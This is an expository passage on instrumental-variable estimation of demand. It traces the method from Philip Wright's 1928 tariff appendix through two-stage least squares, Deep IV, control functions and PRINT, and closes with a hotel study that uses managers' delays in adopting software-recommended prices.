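If u and v are normally distributed, no other feature of the records can distinguish these markets either. The supply slope must lie between 0.6 and 1.67, but the demand slope can be any negative number or zero. If shifts in demand and supply were uncorrelated, the same calculation for Moore's pig iron puts the supply elasticity between about 0.55 and 1.92 but does not narrow down the demand elasticity.

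Adjusting the data can also change which curve an analyst finds. Working pointed out that a correction such as removing a trend may take out many of the shifts in demand while leaving the shifts in supply, which moves the fitted line closer to the demand curve. That helps an analyst who knows what caused the shifts, but the analyst can't learn those causes from the prices and quantities alone.

### Something that shifts only supply

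Wright came back to the problem in the 1920s while studying tariffs at a research institute in Washington. A tariff's effect on prices and imports depends on the elasticities of both supply and demand, so he needed to estimate them separately. He published his solution in an appendix to his book *The Tariff on Animal and Vegetable Oils* (1928), which *The Econometrics Journal* reprinted in 2025 as *Effects of a duty on price and output*.

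His idea was to bring in a third variable, one that affects supply without affecting demand. For a crop, he suggested the yield per acre or the previous year's price. Economists now call such a variable an *instrument*. Write z for the instrument, again measured as a difference from its average. Multiplying the demand equation by z and averaging over all years gives

Cov(z, q) = −b × Cov(z, p) + Cov(z, u).

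Because z has nothing to do with demand, the last term is zero. Dividing by Cov(z, p) leaves

Cov(z, q) / Cov(z, p) = −b.

Suppose weather causes all the supply shifts in the example with the +0.6 slope. Weather that adds one unit to supply at every price lowers the market price by half a unit and raises the quantity sold by half a unit. The ratio of the quantity change to the price change is −1, the true demand slope. Demand still moves much more than supply, but it is as likely to be high in good weather as in bad, so its movements average out.

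The argument requires only that z and u be uncorrelated, so u and v can be correlated. Wright expected population growth to shift both supply and demand to the right. He worked with year-to-year changes, measured from their average, which removes steady growth.

By the same steps, a variable that shifts only demand can be used to estimate the supply slope, c. Wright suggested using the price of a substitute. The curve an instrument helps to estimate therefore depends on which curve it shifts. Rainfall could help to estimate the demand for corn, but if Wright's account of pig iron was correct, rainfall would give the supply slope in that market.

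Wright applied the method to butter and to flaxseed, the source of linseed oil. He also tried a cruder method that used only prices and quantities. He sorted pairs of successive observations by whether price and quantity moved in the same direction or opposite directions, then used the median slope of the first group as the supply elasticity and that of the second as the demand elasticity.

| Product and method | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity |
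|---|---|---|
| Butter, external factors (instruments) | 1.43 | −0.62 |
| Butter, sorted pairs | 1.65 | −0.53 |
| Flaxseed, external factors (instruments) | 2.39 | −0.80 |
| Flaxseed, sorted pairs | 1.88 | −0.81 |

The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks. Sorting the pairs guarantees a negative demand elasticity because it discards every pair with an upward slope. Wright also recommended sorting for estimating demand only when supply varies much more than demand, and for estimating supply only in the opposite case. One product seems unlikely to meet both conditions.

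Wright's instrument estimates used data that included the First World War, with its extreme inflation, and he warned against putting too much confidence in the exact figures. The −0.80 for flaxseed is an average of six estimates from different external factors, and two of those estimates were slightly more negative than −1. He still thought there was strong evidence that demand for both products was inelastic, meaning an elasticity between 0 and −1. He gave no ordinary regression slopes for comparison, so his figures don't show how much difference the instruments made.

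Historians long disagreed about who wrote the appendix. Part of it uses a method that Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist, had invented for tracing causes through diagrams. In *Who Invented IV Regression?*, Stock and Trebbi (2003) compared its style with 45 samples of the two men's writing. For example, Philip used "now" 1.6 times per thousand words and Sewall 0.1 times. All six samples from the appendix matched Philip's style. Style can't show whose idea it was, though. According to the online biography *Philip Green Wright*, letters from the winter of 1925–26 later turned up in which the two worked out the solution together. Sewall had already used instruments in a 1925 study of corn and hogs, but ordinary regression would have worked there. According to Stock and Trebbi, econometricians ignored the appendix and reinvented the method about two decades later.

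### What an instrument must do

An instrument has to meet two conditions:

- *Relevance*: it moves the price, so that Cov(z, p) is not zero.
- *Exogeneity*: it is unrelated to unrecorded demand and affects sales only through the price, so that Cov(z, u) is zero.

The analyst can check relevance by regressing the price on the instrument. Exogeneity is much harder to check because nobody observes u. Estimating u from the fitted demand curve and testing whether it is correlated with z does not help, because the method chooses the slope that makes this correlation exactly zero, even when z is correlated with the true u.

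If the second condition fails, the method returns

−b + Cov(z, u) / Cov(z, p).

Good weather might also make farming families richer, and they might spend some of the money on butter. If weather that adds one unit to supply in the example also adds 0.2 units to demand, it lowers the price by 0.4 and raises the quantity by 0.6, so the estimated slope is −1.5 instead of −1. If the weather shifted demand more than supply, the estimated slope would be positive. More years of data would not correct either mistake.

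The price of iron ore can fail as an instrument for the price of pig iron, even though it seems to shift only supply by changing the cost of production. When industry needs more pig iron, the furnaces need more ore, so demand for pig iron may itself raise the ore price. A strike at the mines might be a better instrument, as long as it doesn't spread to the factories that buy the iron.

A *weak instrument* moves the price only slightly. Failures of exogeneity then distort the estimate more, because the formula divides Cov(z, u) by a smaller number. If weather added only 0.1 units to supply, an effect on demand of 0.02 would change the estimate from −1 to −1.5.

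Even when exogeneity holds exactly, a weak instrument makes the estimates erratic. When the instrument has a variance of 1 and other causes make up the rest of the variation in supply, its true covariance with the price is −0.05. In 100 independent observations, the sampling error of that covariance has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so about one sample in three gives the wrong sign. The estimator divides by the sample covariance, which can fall close to zero on either side, so the estimates can be almost any size. If the instrument had no effect on the price, the estimates would scatter around the ordinary regression slope, +0.6.

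Abbring and colleagues explain that the usual confidence intervals can be badly wrong in this situation. They recommend methods that go back to work by Anderson and Rubin in 1949. In the simplest version, the analyst takes a possible value of b, calculates q + b × p for every observation, and tests whether the result is correlated with the instrument. If the value is correct, q + b × p equals u, and any correlation should be due to chance. The confidence region contains every value that passes the test. With a weak instrument, the region may be very wide because the data contain little information about b.

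Even a good instrument must be combined with assumptions about the form of the demand model. Wright assumed that elasticities stay constant and that other causes shift the whole curve without changing buyers' sensitivity to price. Abbring and colleagues note that his elasticities are no longer identified if demand can take any shape and unrecorded conditions can interact with price in any way.

### Using several instruments at once

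Wright averaged his six estimates for flaxseed. *Two-stage least squares*, which Stock (2011), in *Philip Green Wright, the Identification Problem in Econometrics, and Its Solution*, traces to work by Theil, Basmann and Sargan in the 1950s, combines the instruments before estimating the slope:

1. Regress the price on all the instruments, and use the result to predict the price for each observation.
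2. Regress the quantity on the predicted price.

The predicted price, written p̂, contains only the part of the price that the instruments explain. If they are all unrelated to demand, so is p̂. The second regression has the slope Cov(p̂, q) / Var(p̂). Least squares leaves an error in the first stage that is uncorrelated with p̂, so Var(p̂) equals Cov(p̂, p), and the slope becomes

Cov(p̂, q) / Cov(p̂, p).

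This is Wright's ratio with p̂ as the instrument. If there is only one instrument, z, then p̂ is a multiple of z, the factor cancels, and the result equals Wright's. If there are several, the first stage weights them to best predict the price. Any recorded conditions that affect demand, such as the season, must go into both stages.

Using several instruments also allows a partial check of exogeneity. If they give clearly different demand slopes, at least one instrument is invalid or the model of demand is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two weather variables could both affect farm incomes and so bias the estimates in the same way. Wright's six flaxseed estimates fell on both sides of −1, but he published no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance.

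Using too many instruments makes the estimate worse. Each added instrument lets the first stage fit the price a little better by chance, including the part of the price that comes from demand. If there are as many different instruments as observations, the predicted price equals the actual price, and the second stage gives the ordinary slope of +0.6. A neural network in the first stage can overfit in the same way, so it needs to predict prices for observations outside its training data.

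## Airline tickets: instruments combined with neural networks

Two-stage least squares assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and that every buyer is equally sensitive to price. Neither is likely to hold for airline tickets, since a business traveller may accept a fare that would keep a tourist at home. *Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions by replacing the two regressions with neural networks.

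Their example is an airline that wants to learn from its own records how fares affect sales. Holidays and conferences both raise fares and sales. The airline can add holidays to its model, but the analyst doesn't know when conferences take place, so they cause the same problem as the hotel's trade fairs. Random fares would solve the problem, but they would be expensive, because the airline would sometimes turn passengers away from nearly empty flights with high fares and offer steep discounts on nearly full ones. Hartford and colleagues instead use the cost of fuel as an instrument, assuming that it is unrelated to conferences and affects sales only through fares.

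### Why a predicted fare is not enough

If one network is trained to predict the fare from the fuel cost, and a second to predict sales from that predicted fare, the method works only when demand is a straight line. The average of a straight line over several fares equals its value at the average fare, which is generally not true of a curve.

Take an invented route with three possible fares. On average it would sell 260 tickets at 100 dollars, 180 at 200 dollars and 140 at 400 dollars. Half of all dates have a conference, which adds 90 tickets to these figures, and the other dates fall 90 short of them. Conferences are equally common at every fuel cost. The airline's fares and average sales are:

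| Fuel cost | Fares charged | Average fare | Average tickets sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 on all dates | 200 | 180 |
| Medium | 400 on conference dates, 100 on other dates | 250 | 200 |
| High | 400 on all dates | 400 | 140 |

If the three fuel costs are equally common, an ordinary network trained on fares and sales predicts 170 tickets at 100 dollars, 180 at 200 dollars and 170 at 400 dollars. Its predictions barely change with price because many of the 400-dollar fares fall on conference dates.

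The version with predicted fares also goes wrong. Its first network predicts average fares of 200, 250 and 400 dollars, and its second learns to match these with sales of 180, 200 and 140. It therefore predicts that raising the fare from 200 to 250 dollars sells 20 more tickets, even though the instrument is sound. Average sales are highest at the medium fuel cost because cutting the fare from 200 to 100 dollars gains 80 passengers, while raising it from 200 to 400 loses only 40.

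### How Deep IV works

Deep IV keeps the whole range of likely fares instead of only their average:

1. Train a network to estimate how likely each fare is, given the fuel cost and recorded circumstances such as holidays.
2. Train a second network to predict sales at any fare. For each record, average its predictions over the fares from step 1, and adjust the network so that this average comes closer to actual sales.

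Write h(p) for average demand at fare p. On the invented route, the second step amounts to solving three equations:

h(200) = 180

½ × h(100) + ½ × h(400) = 200

h(400) = 140

The solution is h(100) = 260, which is correct. The effect of conferences cancels out because they are equally common at every fuel cost. The cancellation also requires a conference to add the same number of passengers at every fare. If conference visitors were also less sensitive to fares, the method's basic equation would no longer hold.

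The fuel cost must also vary enough. Without the high fuel cost, only the first two equations would remain, and a demand curve that rises by 0.4 tickets per dollar would satisfy both (140 tickets at 100 dollars, 180 at 200 and 260 at 400). *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, points out that in circumstances where the instrument doesn't move the price at all, training pushes the estimated price effect toward zero. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that passengers don't care about fares.

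Real fares take many values, so the first network describes them with a mixture of bell curves, and the second stage draws random fares from that mixture. Each training step multiplies the average prediction error by the average rate at which the prediction changes as the network's weights change. Estimating both averages from the same random fare would bias their product, so the method draws an independent fare for each.

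Hartford and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses a single draw, which in effect fits sales to each drawn fare separately instead of to the average over fares. On the invented route, the model would learn 200, 180 and 160 tickets instead of 260, 180 and 140, so its price effect would have the right sign but be far too weak. They offer no guarantee for the shortcut and expect it to do worse with unlimited data, but in their simulations it tended to do better when computing time was limited.

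An analyst can test both stages on held-out records. The second-stage test compares actual sales with predictions averaged over the likely fares, so a model doesn't score better by learning the confounded association. On the invented route, the ordinary network's curve implies average sales of 180, 170 and 170 at the three fuel costs, while the actual averages are 180, 200 and 140. The correct curve matches all three. But the analyst can't use this test to check whether the instrument is valid, because the test relies on that assumption.

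### Errors as confounding grows

To measure errors against a known truth, Hartford and colleagues simulated prices and sales with these equations:

price = 25 + (z + 3) × ψ + v

sales = 100 + s × ψ + (ψ − 2) × price + e

Here z is the instrument, s is one of seven customer types, and ψ varies over time along a complicated curve. The hidden parts of price and sales, v and e, have a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0 there is no confounding, and at ρ = 1 v determines e exactly. Each model was trained on the simulated records, and its predictions were then compared with true demand over a fixed set of prices.

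The ordinary network's error grew with ρ. Even at low levels of confounding, it did far worse than two-stage least squares, even though two-stage least squares cannot represent the curve in ψ. The errors of two-stage least squares and Deep IV hardly changed with ρ. Deep IV had the lowest error throughout and, unlike two-stage least squares, improved with more data.

In this simulation, however, the learned slope never becomes positive. At a given time, the instrument contributes ψ² to the variance of the price and v contributes 1, so by the omitted-variable formula the learned slope is too high by ρ / (ψ² + 1). Halfway through the simulated period, ψ is −1 and the true slope is −3, so a perfectly trained ordinary network would learn −2.5 under the strongest confounding (ρ = 1). The error never exceeds 1 and the true slope is always below −1.9, so the learned slope stays negative.

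### Later methods on the same benchmark

The airline simulation became a standard benchmark for methods of this kind. Later versions use a different sales equation, in which price sensitivity depends on the customer type as well as the time.

*Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020) presents DFIV, a method that learns a set of functions of the price, predicts each function from the instrument, and builds the demand curve as a weighted sum of the functions. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, DFIV needs only the average of each function and doesn't have to estimate the full distribution of prices. DFIV did better than every other method in the paper's comparison, although DeepGMM may have done worse because of how it handled recorded circumstances.

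*Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning* (2024) proposes DML-IV, which is designed so that small errors in the first stage have little effect on the second. Across 20 runs per method, DML-IV had lower errors than the other instrument methods at every dataset size, and a version that needs less computation matched it.

Each method ranked first in the paper that introduced it, so these rankings are not independent evidence of which is best. The benchmark also doesn't test how the methods perform with invalid instruments, because its instrument, fuel cost, is valid by construction.

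Real fuel costs would be a harder test. Fuel prices often rise when the economy is strong, which is also when companies send more people to conferences. Rival airlines pay more for fuel at the same time, and if they raise their fares, some of their passengers may switch to the airline being studied. Both effects would make passengers look less sensitive to an airline's own fares than they are. Fuel costs also change for many flights at once, so a million ticket sales contain far fewer than a million independent observations of the instrument.

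### Keeping the residual instead

The *control function*, which Petrin and Train applied to models of consumer choice in 2010, is another way to use an instrument:

1. Predict the price from costs and recorded circumstances, and keep the residual, which is the actual price minus the predicted one.
2. Fit the demand model to the actual price, the recorded circumstances and the residual.

Yang and Kimoto (2026), in *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables*, explain the idea with a box of Cheerios that usually costs $3.00. If the shop raises the price to $3.10 because its costs have gone up, and those costs predict the whole increase, the residual stays the same. If the shop raises the price because it expects unusually strong demand, the predicted price stays the same and the residual rises by ten cents. The residual therefore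 stands in for the unrecorded demand, and the model can compare weeks that have the same residual but different prices.

On the invented airline route, the 400-dollar fare has a residual of 150 when the fuel cost is medium and zero when it is high. Average sales at that fare are 230 tickets in the first case and 140 in the second, so a residual of 150 goes with 90 extra tickets. Among dates with a residual of zero, raising the fare from 200 to 400 dollars lowers sales from 180 to 140, which is the true effect.

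The 100-dollar fare occurs only with a residual of −150, and sells 170 tickets. To recover the correct figure of 260, the analyst has to assume that a residual of −150 goes with 90 fewer tickets. Deep IV doesn't need that assumption. The control function has the advantage of working with ordinary models of how customers choose between products, in which hidden demand doesn't simply add a fixed number of sales. In a linear model, the control function gives the same price effect as two-stage least squares.

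Errors in the price prediction carry over to the residual. A network that overfits removes some of the demand-driven price changes from the residual. One that misses part of the effect of costs leaves harmless cost-driven price changes in it, and the demand model treats these as signs of demand.

### Cereal prices: one dataset, five machine-learned residuals

Yang and Kimoto show that plugging a machine-learned prediction directly into the final model can make that model's confidence intervals unreliable. The first-stage error carries over into the final estimate, and for flexible models it often shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the sample grows, so the intervals narrow faster than the estimate improves.

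They showed this in simulations by adding errors of a known size to the true first stage. When those errors shrank slowly, 54 per cent of the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value with 200 observations, and almost none did with 2,000. When the errors shrank faster, coverage still fell from 89 to 82 per cent.

Their remedy uses double machine learning, which trains the first stage on separate data and adds a correction that makes the final estimate much less sensitive to first-stage errors. This brought coverage in the same simulations back to about 95 per cent. In a second design, coverage still fell to 79 per cent when first-stage errors shrank slowly, so the correction can't make up for a poor first-stage prediction.

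They then applied the corrected method to cereal sales from the Dominick's chain, covering 4,363 store-weeks in 86 stores. The model explains how customers divided their purchases between Cheerios, Rice Krispies and Grape-Nuts. It predicts prices from promotions and what the chain paid for its stock. They compared it with the original Petrin–Train approach, with an ordinary linear regression for prices. A negative price coefficient means that a cereal loses share when its relative price rises.

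| First-stage model | Price coefficient (standard error) | Residual coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (benchmark) | −0.617 (0.486) | −0.686 (0.714) |
| Local quadratic regression | −0.622 (0.350) | 0.917 (0.729) |
| XGBoost | −0.515 (0.304) | 5.499 (1.822) |
| Penalised splines | 0.096 (0.386) | 0.001 (0.881) |
| LASSO | −0.682 (0.333) | 3.444 (1.353) |
| Random forest | −0.806 (0.297) | −3.697 (4.013) |

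Changing the first-stage model moved the price coefficient from −0.806 to slightly above zero. The standard errors are large, and only LASSO and the random forest give 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero. The residual coefficients differ even more between models. The coefficient should be positive if stores raised prices when they expected strong demand, but it is clearly positive only for XGBoost and LASSO.

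With penalised splines, the separate equations for Cheerios and Rice Krispies gave negative price coefficients of −0.759 and −0.954. Both estimates were very imprecise, with standard errors of 0.680 and 0.545. The positive coefficient came from combining the two sets of estimates. Yang and Kimoto used weights based on the errors of all five coefficients and the correlations between them, which can produce a value outside the range of the originals.

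The costs may also be a poor instrument. Dominick's recorded cost as the average amount it had paid for the stock on hand, which depends on past sales and on when the chain restocked. Yang and Kimoto tested whether these costs still helped to predict the model's errors after accounting for actual prices, predicted prices and promotions. For four of the five machine-learning models, the test found evidence that they did. This result does not refute the method, which requires only the weaker condition that the errors average zero given the predicted prices. But it suggests that costs are related to sales in some way the model misses. Bray and colleagues' grocery experiment is another reason for caution, since using wholesale prices as an instrument did not bring their observational estimates into line with the experimental ones.

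### When the instrument affects demand directly

Miao, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables* that instruments for prices are often invalid, because the variables that move prices most tend to affect customers' decisions directly. For example, a car lender's annual percentage rate (APR) strongly affects the total cost of a loan, but borrowers may also consider the rate itself when deciding whether to accept.

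The first example shows what a seller can lose by ignoring hidden demand. At price P, a firm sells 4 + X + U − P units, where X is a recorded customer type, either 0 or 1, and U is hidden demand, either −1 or 1. All four combinations of X and U are equally likely. The firm charges 3 when hidden demand is high and 1 when it is low.

| Customer type | Hidden demand | Price | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
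| 0 | Low | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | High | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | Low | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | High | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In the data, each type of customer buys the same amount at both prices, so price seems to have no effect on demand. In fact, raising the price by one reduces sales by one unit. An analyst who picks the price with the higher average revenue charges everyone 3 and expects to earn 7.5 per customer. But at that price the two types buy 1 and 2 units on average, so the firm earns 4.5 per customer.

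A firm that can't observe hidden demand does best by setting prices based on each customer type's average demand. Type X buys 4 + X − price units on average, so revenue is highest when the price is half of 4 + X. The firm should charge 2 to type 0 and 2.5 to type 1, earning 4 and 6.25, or 5.125 on average.

The firm earned 5 at its original prices. The naive policy reduces that revenue by 10 per cent, while the best policy without hidden information raises it by only 2.5 per cent. If the firm kept using what it knows about hidden demand and set its prices optimally, it would earn 5.375.

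Miao and colleagues propose PRINT, a method that allows the instrument to affect revenue directly. In exchange, it assumes that past prices were unrelated to any hidden factor that changes how revenue responds to price. Hidden factors may still influence both price and revenue, but only if their effect on revenue is the same at every price.

This assumption rules out the firm in the example. Its revenue is (4 + X + U) × price − price², so hidden demand multiplies the price, and the firm also based its prices on hidden demand. The assumption rules out the hotel with trade fairs for the same reason. Miao and colleagues explicitly exclude such sellers. Their method is meant for cases such as a lender whose rates depend on its unrecorded funding costs but not on borrowers' unrecorded willingness to pay.

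PRINT learns from changes in the spread of prices. In a simplified version, revenue changes by β for each extra dollar of price, and w is hidden revenue that doesn't depend on the price. Among loans with the same APR, the direct effect of the APR is the same for every loan, so it drops out of the covariance:

Cov(price, revenue) = β × Var(price) + Cov(price, w)

Suppose the last term is the same at every APR. At a low APR, the price has a variance of 1 and a covariance with revenue of 2.5. At a high APR, the figures are 4 and 5.5. Both rise by 3, so β is 1. An ordinary regression would give 2.5 at the low APR and about 1.4 at the high one. The full method uses more equations to estimate how the effect changes with the price. An instrument that shifts the average price without changing the spread would be enough for two-stage least squares but not for PRINT.

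In simulations that met these assumptions, PRINT's losses relative to the best policy fell as the data grew, while those of two methods that ignored hidden factors stayed roughly flat. Miao and colleagues then used records from an American online car lender, leaving out a rival's interest rate to create a hidden factor. PRINT's prices had an expected revenue of 892 dollars per application, compared with 832 for the lender's own prices and 46 for a regression that ignored hidden factors.

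These scores are weak evidence that PRINT would earn more in practice. They come from a demand model fitted to the lender's past prices and sales, so any confounding in those records could distort them. The APR is also an awkward instrument for this method. On a standard loan, the amount, term and APR determine the monthly payment. That payment and a recorded market interest rate determine the price as Miao and colleagues define it. If the model includes all of these variables, it leaves hardly any of the unexplained price variation that PRINT needs.

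## Hotel rooms: using the delay between a recommended price and the price charged

Athey presented her hotel example at a conference in September 2017 to warn that hotels tend to be full when prices are high, even though raising prices doesn't fill rooms. She suggested that hotels could use randomised price experiments, natural experiments or instruments to learn what a price rise would do. Small hotels often lack the resources to run randomised experiments, and good instruments are rare.

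Rust and Cho (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Hotel Pricing*, studied 37 months of booking records from a luxury hotel in a major American city. Room prices for quiet dates generally fell as the date approached, but prices for busy dates, when the managers expected to sell out, could rise steeply in the last few days. The hotel's prices also moved closely with those of its competitors, which presumably had many of the same busy dates.

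An instrument for hotel prices has to change from one booking day to the next for the same night's stay. Hotel costs rarely change that often, and the features of competing rooms change only over years. That leaves prices at hotels in other regions, which might reflect shared changes in costs. But distant hotels can also share good weather, which raises demand at all of them.

In *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2021) tried such instruments on nine European hotels and mostly estimated that higher prices raised demand. For one resort hotel, they then dropped bookings from the last 15 days before arrival, because weather forecasts are unreliable further ahead. The estimated effect of price was then about zero, and it became negative only when they also controlled for the prices that the hotel's software had recommended.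 The recommendations evidently contained information about demand missing from the rest of the data, and the paper's main method relies on this.

### Managers who follow advice late

The records cover about 14 months, with more than five million daily price observations and about 60,000 bookings. Eight of the hotels are in resorts and one is in a city. Most are family businesses with about 50 rooms. All nine buy pricing advice from the same company, whose software recommends a price for every room type and date. The company bases these recommendations on each hotel's bookings, the weather, public holidays, local events and competitors' prices. It also trains managers to pass on what they hear about local demand.

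Prices change only after a manager logs in, looks at the recommendations, and confirms which ones to update. Updating two months of prices at a typical hotel means changing about 300 by hand. When a recommendation rose by one euro, the price rose by only about 10 cents on average over the next ten days. But when managers did change a price, they moved it by about 94 cents for each euro of change in the recommendation.

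The delays cost the hotels little. Garcia and colleagues estimate that an average hotel would lose about 40 euros a day if all of its 2,000 or so current prices were wrong by 7 euros. Like the store managers' pricing errors, these small mistakes hardly affect profit but can be very useful to an analyst.

To see why, suppose the two demand formulas for the hotel with trade fairs now describe the bookings it takes each day for stays in one particular week. On Monday, the organisers announce a trade fair for that week. The software immediately raises its recommendation from 100 to 200 dollars, but the manager doesn't change the price until Wednesday.

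| Booking day | Recommended price | Price charged | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Tuesday | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Wednesday | 200 | 200 | 160 |

Comparing Sunday with Wednesday gives a misleading slope of +0.8 bookings per dollar. Comparing Tuesday with Wednesday gives the correct slope, −0.4, because the recommendation stays the same and only the price changes. The delay produces a busy period with a low price, a combination missing from the hotel's original records. It is a natural experiment, much like the price thresholds in ride-hailing software that another economist has used to measure demand.

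If the hotel let the software set its prices, the recommended and actual prices would always be the same. The records would then contain no such comparison, however much demand data the software recorded.

### What the recommendation has to contain

Garcia and colleagues describe the manager's price as

price = g(r, x, m) + v

where r is the recommended price, x stands for recorded conditions such as the season, and m is the manager's own information about demand. The function g can take any form. The last term, v, covers everything else that moves the price, such as a manager being too busy to log in. In simplified form, bookings are

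bookings = β × price + effect of x + d + noise

where β is the price effect and d is demand that the advising company knows about but the analyst doesn't.

The key assumption is that m contains nothing about demand that isn't already in d. The recommendation must also reveal d. Among nights with the same recorded conditions, each level of demand must lead to a different recommendation, so that an analyst who sees the recommendation can work out the demand behind it. It is then possible to replace d with a function of r and x:

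bookings = β × price + effect of x + f(r, x) + noise.

Every term except the noise now depends on something in the records. If v is unrelated to the noise, the analyst can find β by comparing demand at different prices under the same recommendation and conditions. The recommendation serves the same purpose as the residual in the cereal study, but the analyst can read the recommendation from the records, while the residual had to be estimated from costs.

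The recommended price may be an imperfect measure of demand, because the software might recommend a high price when many people want to come or when few rooms are left. Garcia and colleagues don't list the number of rooms left among the controls for their estimates. If the recommendation reflects both demand and the number of rooms left, an old price that the manager hasn't yet changed could still carry some information about demand.

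### When the manager knows about an event missing from the software

Suppose the manager hears about the trade fair but never tells the advising company. The software keeps recommending 100 dollars while the manager charges 200. Because the recommendation stays the same, controlling for it does not change the estimated slope, which is +0.8 again.

A few such events can do a lot of damage because controlling for the recommendation removes much of the other variation in price. Take nights with the same recommendation, and suppose delays put the price 20 dollars above or below its average. Events missing from the software move it another 10 dollars up or down, and demand moves by 12 bookings in the same direction, the same proportion as in the trade-fair example. The omitted-variable formula gives

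−0.4 + 12 × 10 / (400 + 100) = −0.16.

The manager's private knowledge accounts for only a fifth of the remaining variation in price, but it makes the estimated price effect less than half its true size. If it accounted for more than a third, the estimate would change sign, and higher prices would appear to raise demand.

Garcia and colleagues have several reasons to think that the managers were mostly late rather than better informed. The timing of price changes seems to follow the managers' work schedules. One manager made 47 per cent of all changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays, while in the two largest hotels the recommendations changed much more evenly through the week. Managers also often accepted every recommendation for a room type and week at once, and these bulk acceptances account for about half of all price changes.

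Another test examined the part of each price change that was not explained by a change in the recommended price. This part rose by 0.96 euros for each euro of the average price change for the same room type on other nights of that week, but by only 0.04 euros for each euro of the hotel's other price changes that day. Garcia and colleagues argue that private information about demand would have affected those other prices too. But a local event affects demand in one week, and the other prices include rooms in every other week, so this test could easily miss the hotel's response to such an event.

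They say the method fails when, for example, a loan officer overrides a computer's advice after learning something about the applicant in person. It may also fail for the luxury hotel that Rust and Cho studied, where managers regularly disregarded the software's recommendations because they considered them too low. If the managers always charged 10 per cent more than the software recommended, the method would still work, because g can take any form. It would fail if they added more on dates when they expected stronger demand than the software predicted.

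The company that recommends prices may also have reasons to bias its recommendations. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner argued in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (2022) that because changing prices takes effort, managers' interests differ from the company's, and in their model the recommendations are strategically biased as a result. A recommendation that is always too high can still reveal demand, but it would be a problem if the software gave the same recommendation for several different levels of demand.

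### Two ways to use the delays

The simpler method uses only days on which a manager copied every recommendation for a week of arrival dates. Garcia and colleagues compared bookings on each of those days with bookings the day before, when the recommendations were already in place but the manager had not yet acted on them. They used similar rooms in other hotels, for the same arrival week, to remove changes in demand that affected all the hotels.

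This gave a *semi-elasticity* of −1.2, meaning that raising the price by one euro reduced bookings by about 1.2 per cent. The estimated effect became slightly positive when the data included weeks in which the new prices did not all match the recommendations. Some of those price changes were probably responses to new information about demand.

Even the matching changes may not be a perfect experiment. On those days, bookings also fell by about 0.8 percentage points (from an average booking rate of 3.8 per cent) regardless of the size of the price change, so something besides the price may have changed. The method also needs far more bookings than a small hotel takes. On an average day, a given room type and arrival date has only a 2.4 per cent chance of receiving a booking, so most comparisons are between two days with no bookings. Garcia and colleagues had to combine all nine hotels to get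 a usable estimate.

Their preferred method uses every day in the records and can produce an estimate for each hotel. It controls for the recommended price, the season, the weekday, the room type and the number of days before arrival. Managers may respond differently to recommendations at different times, so it also allows for combinations of these variables. That makes more than 500 possible controls, while half of the hotels have fewer than 7,500 bookings. A procedure called *double selection* chooses among them:

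1. Use LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables with little predictive value, to find the controls that predict the price.
2. Use it again to find the controls that predict bookings.
3. Run an ordinary regression of bookings on the price and every control chosen in either step.

Choosing controls only for how well they predict bookings could exclude a variable that has a modest effect on bookings but is closely tied to the price. Leaving it out could bias the estimated price effect considerably, and step 1 guards against this.

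### Estimates with and without the recommended price

Garcia and colleagues estimated a separate price effect for each of nine hotels and reported the third, fifth and seventh most negative. They ranked the hotels separately for each method, so a column may show different hotels for different methods. The figures are percentage changes in bookings for a one-euro price increase.

| Method | Third of nine | Fifth (median) | Seventh |
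|---|---|---|---|
| Many possible controls, no recommended price | −0.38 | −0.15 | +0.27 |
| Recommended price and room type only | −2.34 | −0.59 | +0.23 |
| Recommended price and many possible controls | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.18 |

Without the recommended price, even a model with many seasonal controls estimated that price had a positive effect on demand at some hotels and a very weak effect at the median hotel. Adding the recommended price made the median effect more than three times as large, but the figures depend on the form of the model. Two versions that allow for percentage effects or for the many days without bookings give median effects of −0.29 and −0.92, and an effect slightly above zero at the seventh hotel.

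The before-and-after estimate of −1.2 supports the negative sign but gives little information about the size of the effect. Its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −2.1 to −0.3, which includes both the preferred median of −0.54 and an effect almost four times as large.

The preferred median, −0.54, may still be too close to zero. Standard rooms in the data cost about 160 euros a night, and at that price it corresponds to an elasticity of about −0.9. A hotel facing an elasticity between 0 and −1 could earn more by raising its price. Garcia and colleagues calculate a plausible profit margin of about 55 per cent for the median hotel, but they use an effect of −0.38 and a price of 477 euros, the average spending on a whole booking. The estimated effect appears to refer to the price of one night.

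They also tested the methods on simulated bookings, where they knew the true effect. In the main simulation, the true effect was −1.39, but the estimate that left out the recommendations was +0.56, which has the wrong sign. The before-and-after method gave −1.10 with a standard error of 0.39, and double selection gave −1.62 with a standard error of 0.16. Double selection also came close when managers only partly followed the recommendations, estimating −3.43 when the true effect was −3.92. However, the simulated managers learned about changes in demand from the recommendations, so these tests don't cover cases where a manager knows about an event that is missing from the software.

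### Early and late bookings

Garcia and colleagues had enough data on the city hotel and one large resort hotel to estimate separate effects for early and late bookings:

| Days before arrival | City hotel (standard error) | Resort hotel (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | −1.83 (0.58) | −2.15 (0.21) |
| 51 to 100 | −1.15 (0.58) | −1.61 (0.23) |
| 21 to 50 | −0.31 (0.56) | −1.41 (0.19) |
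| 0 to 20 | −0.81 (0.34) | −1.78 (0.12) |

At both hotels, customers who booked earliest were the most sensitive to price, and those who booked 21 to 50 days ahead were the least sensitive. The difference is fairly clear for the resort hotel but could be due to chance for the city hotel.

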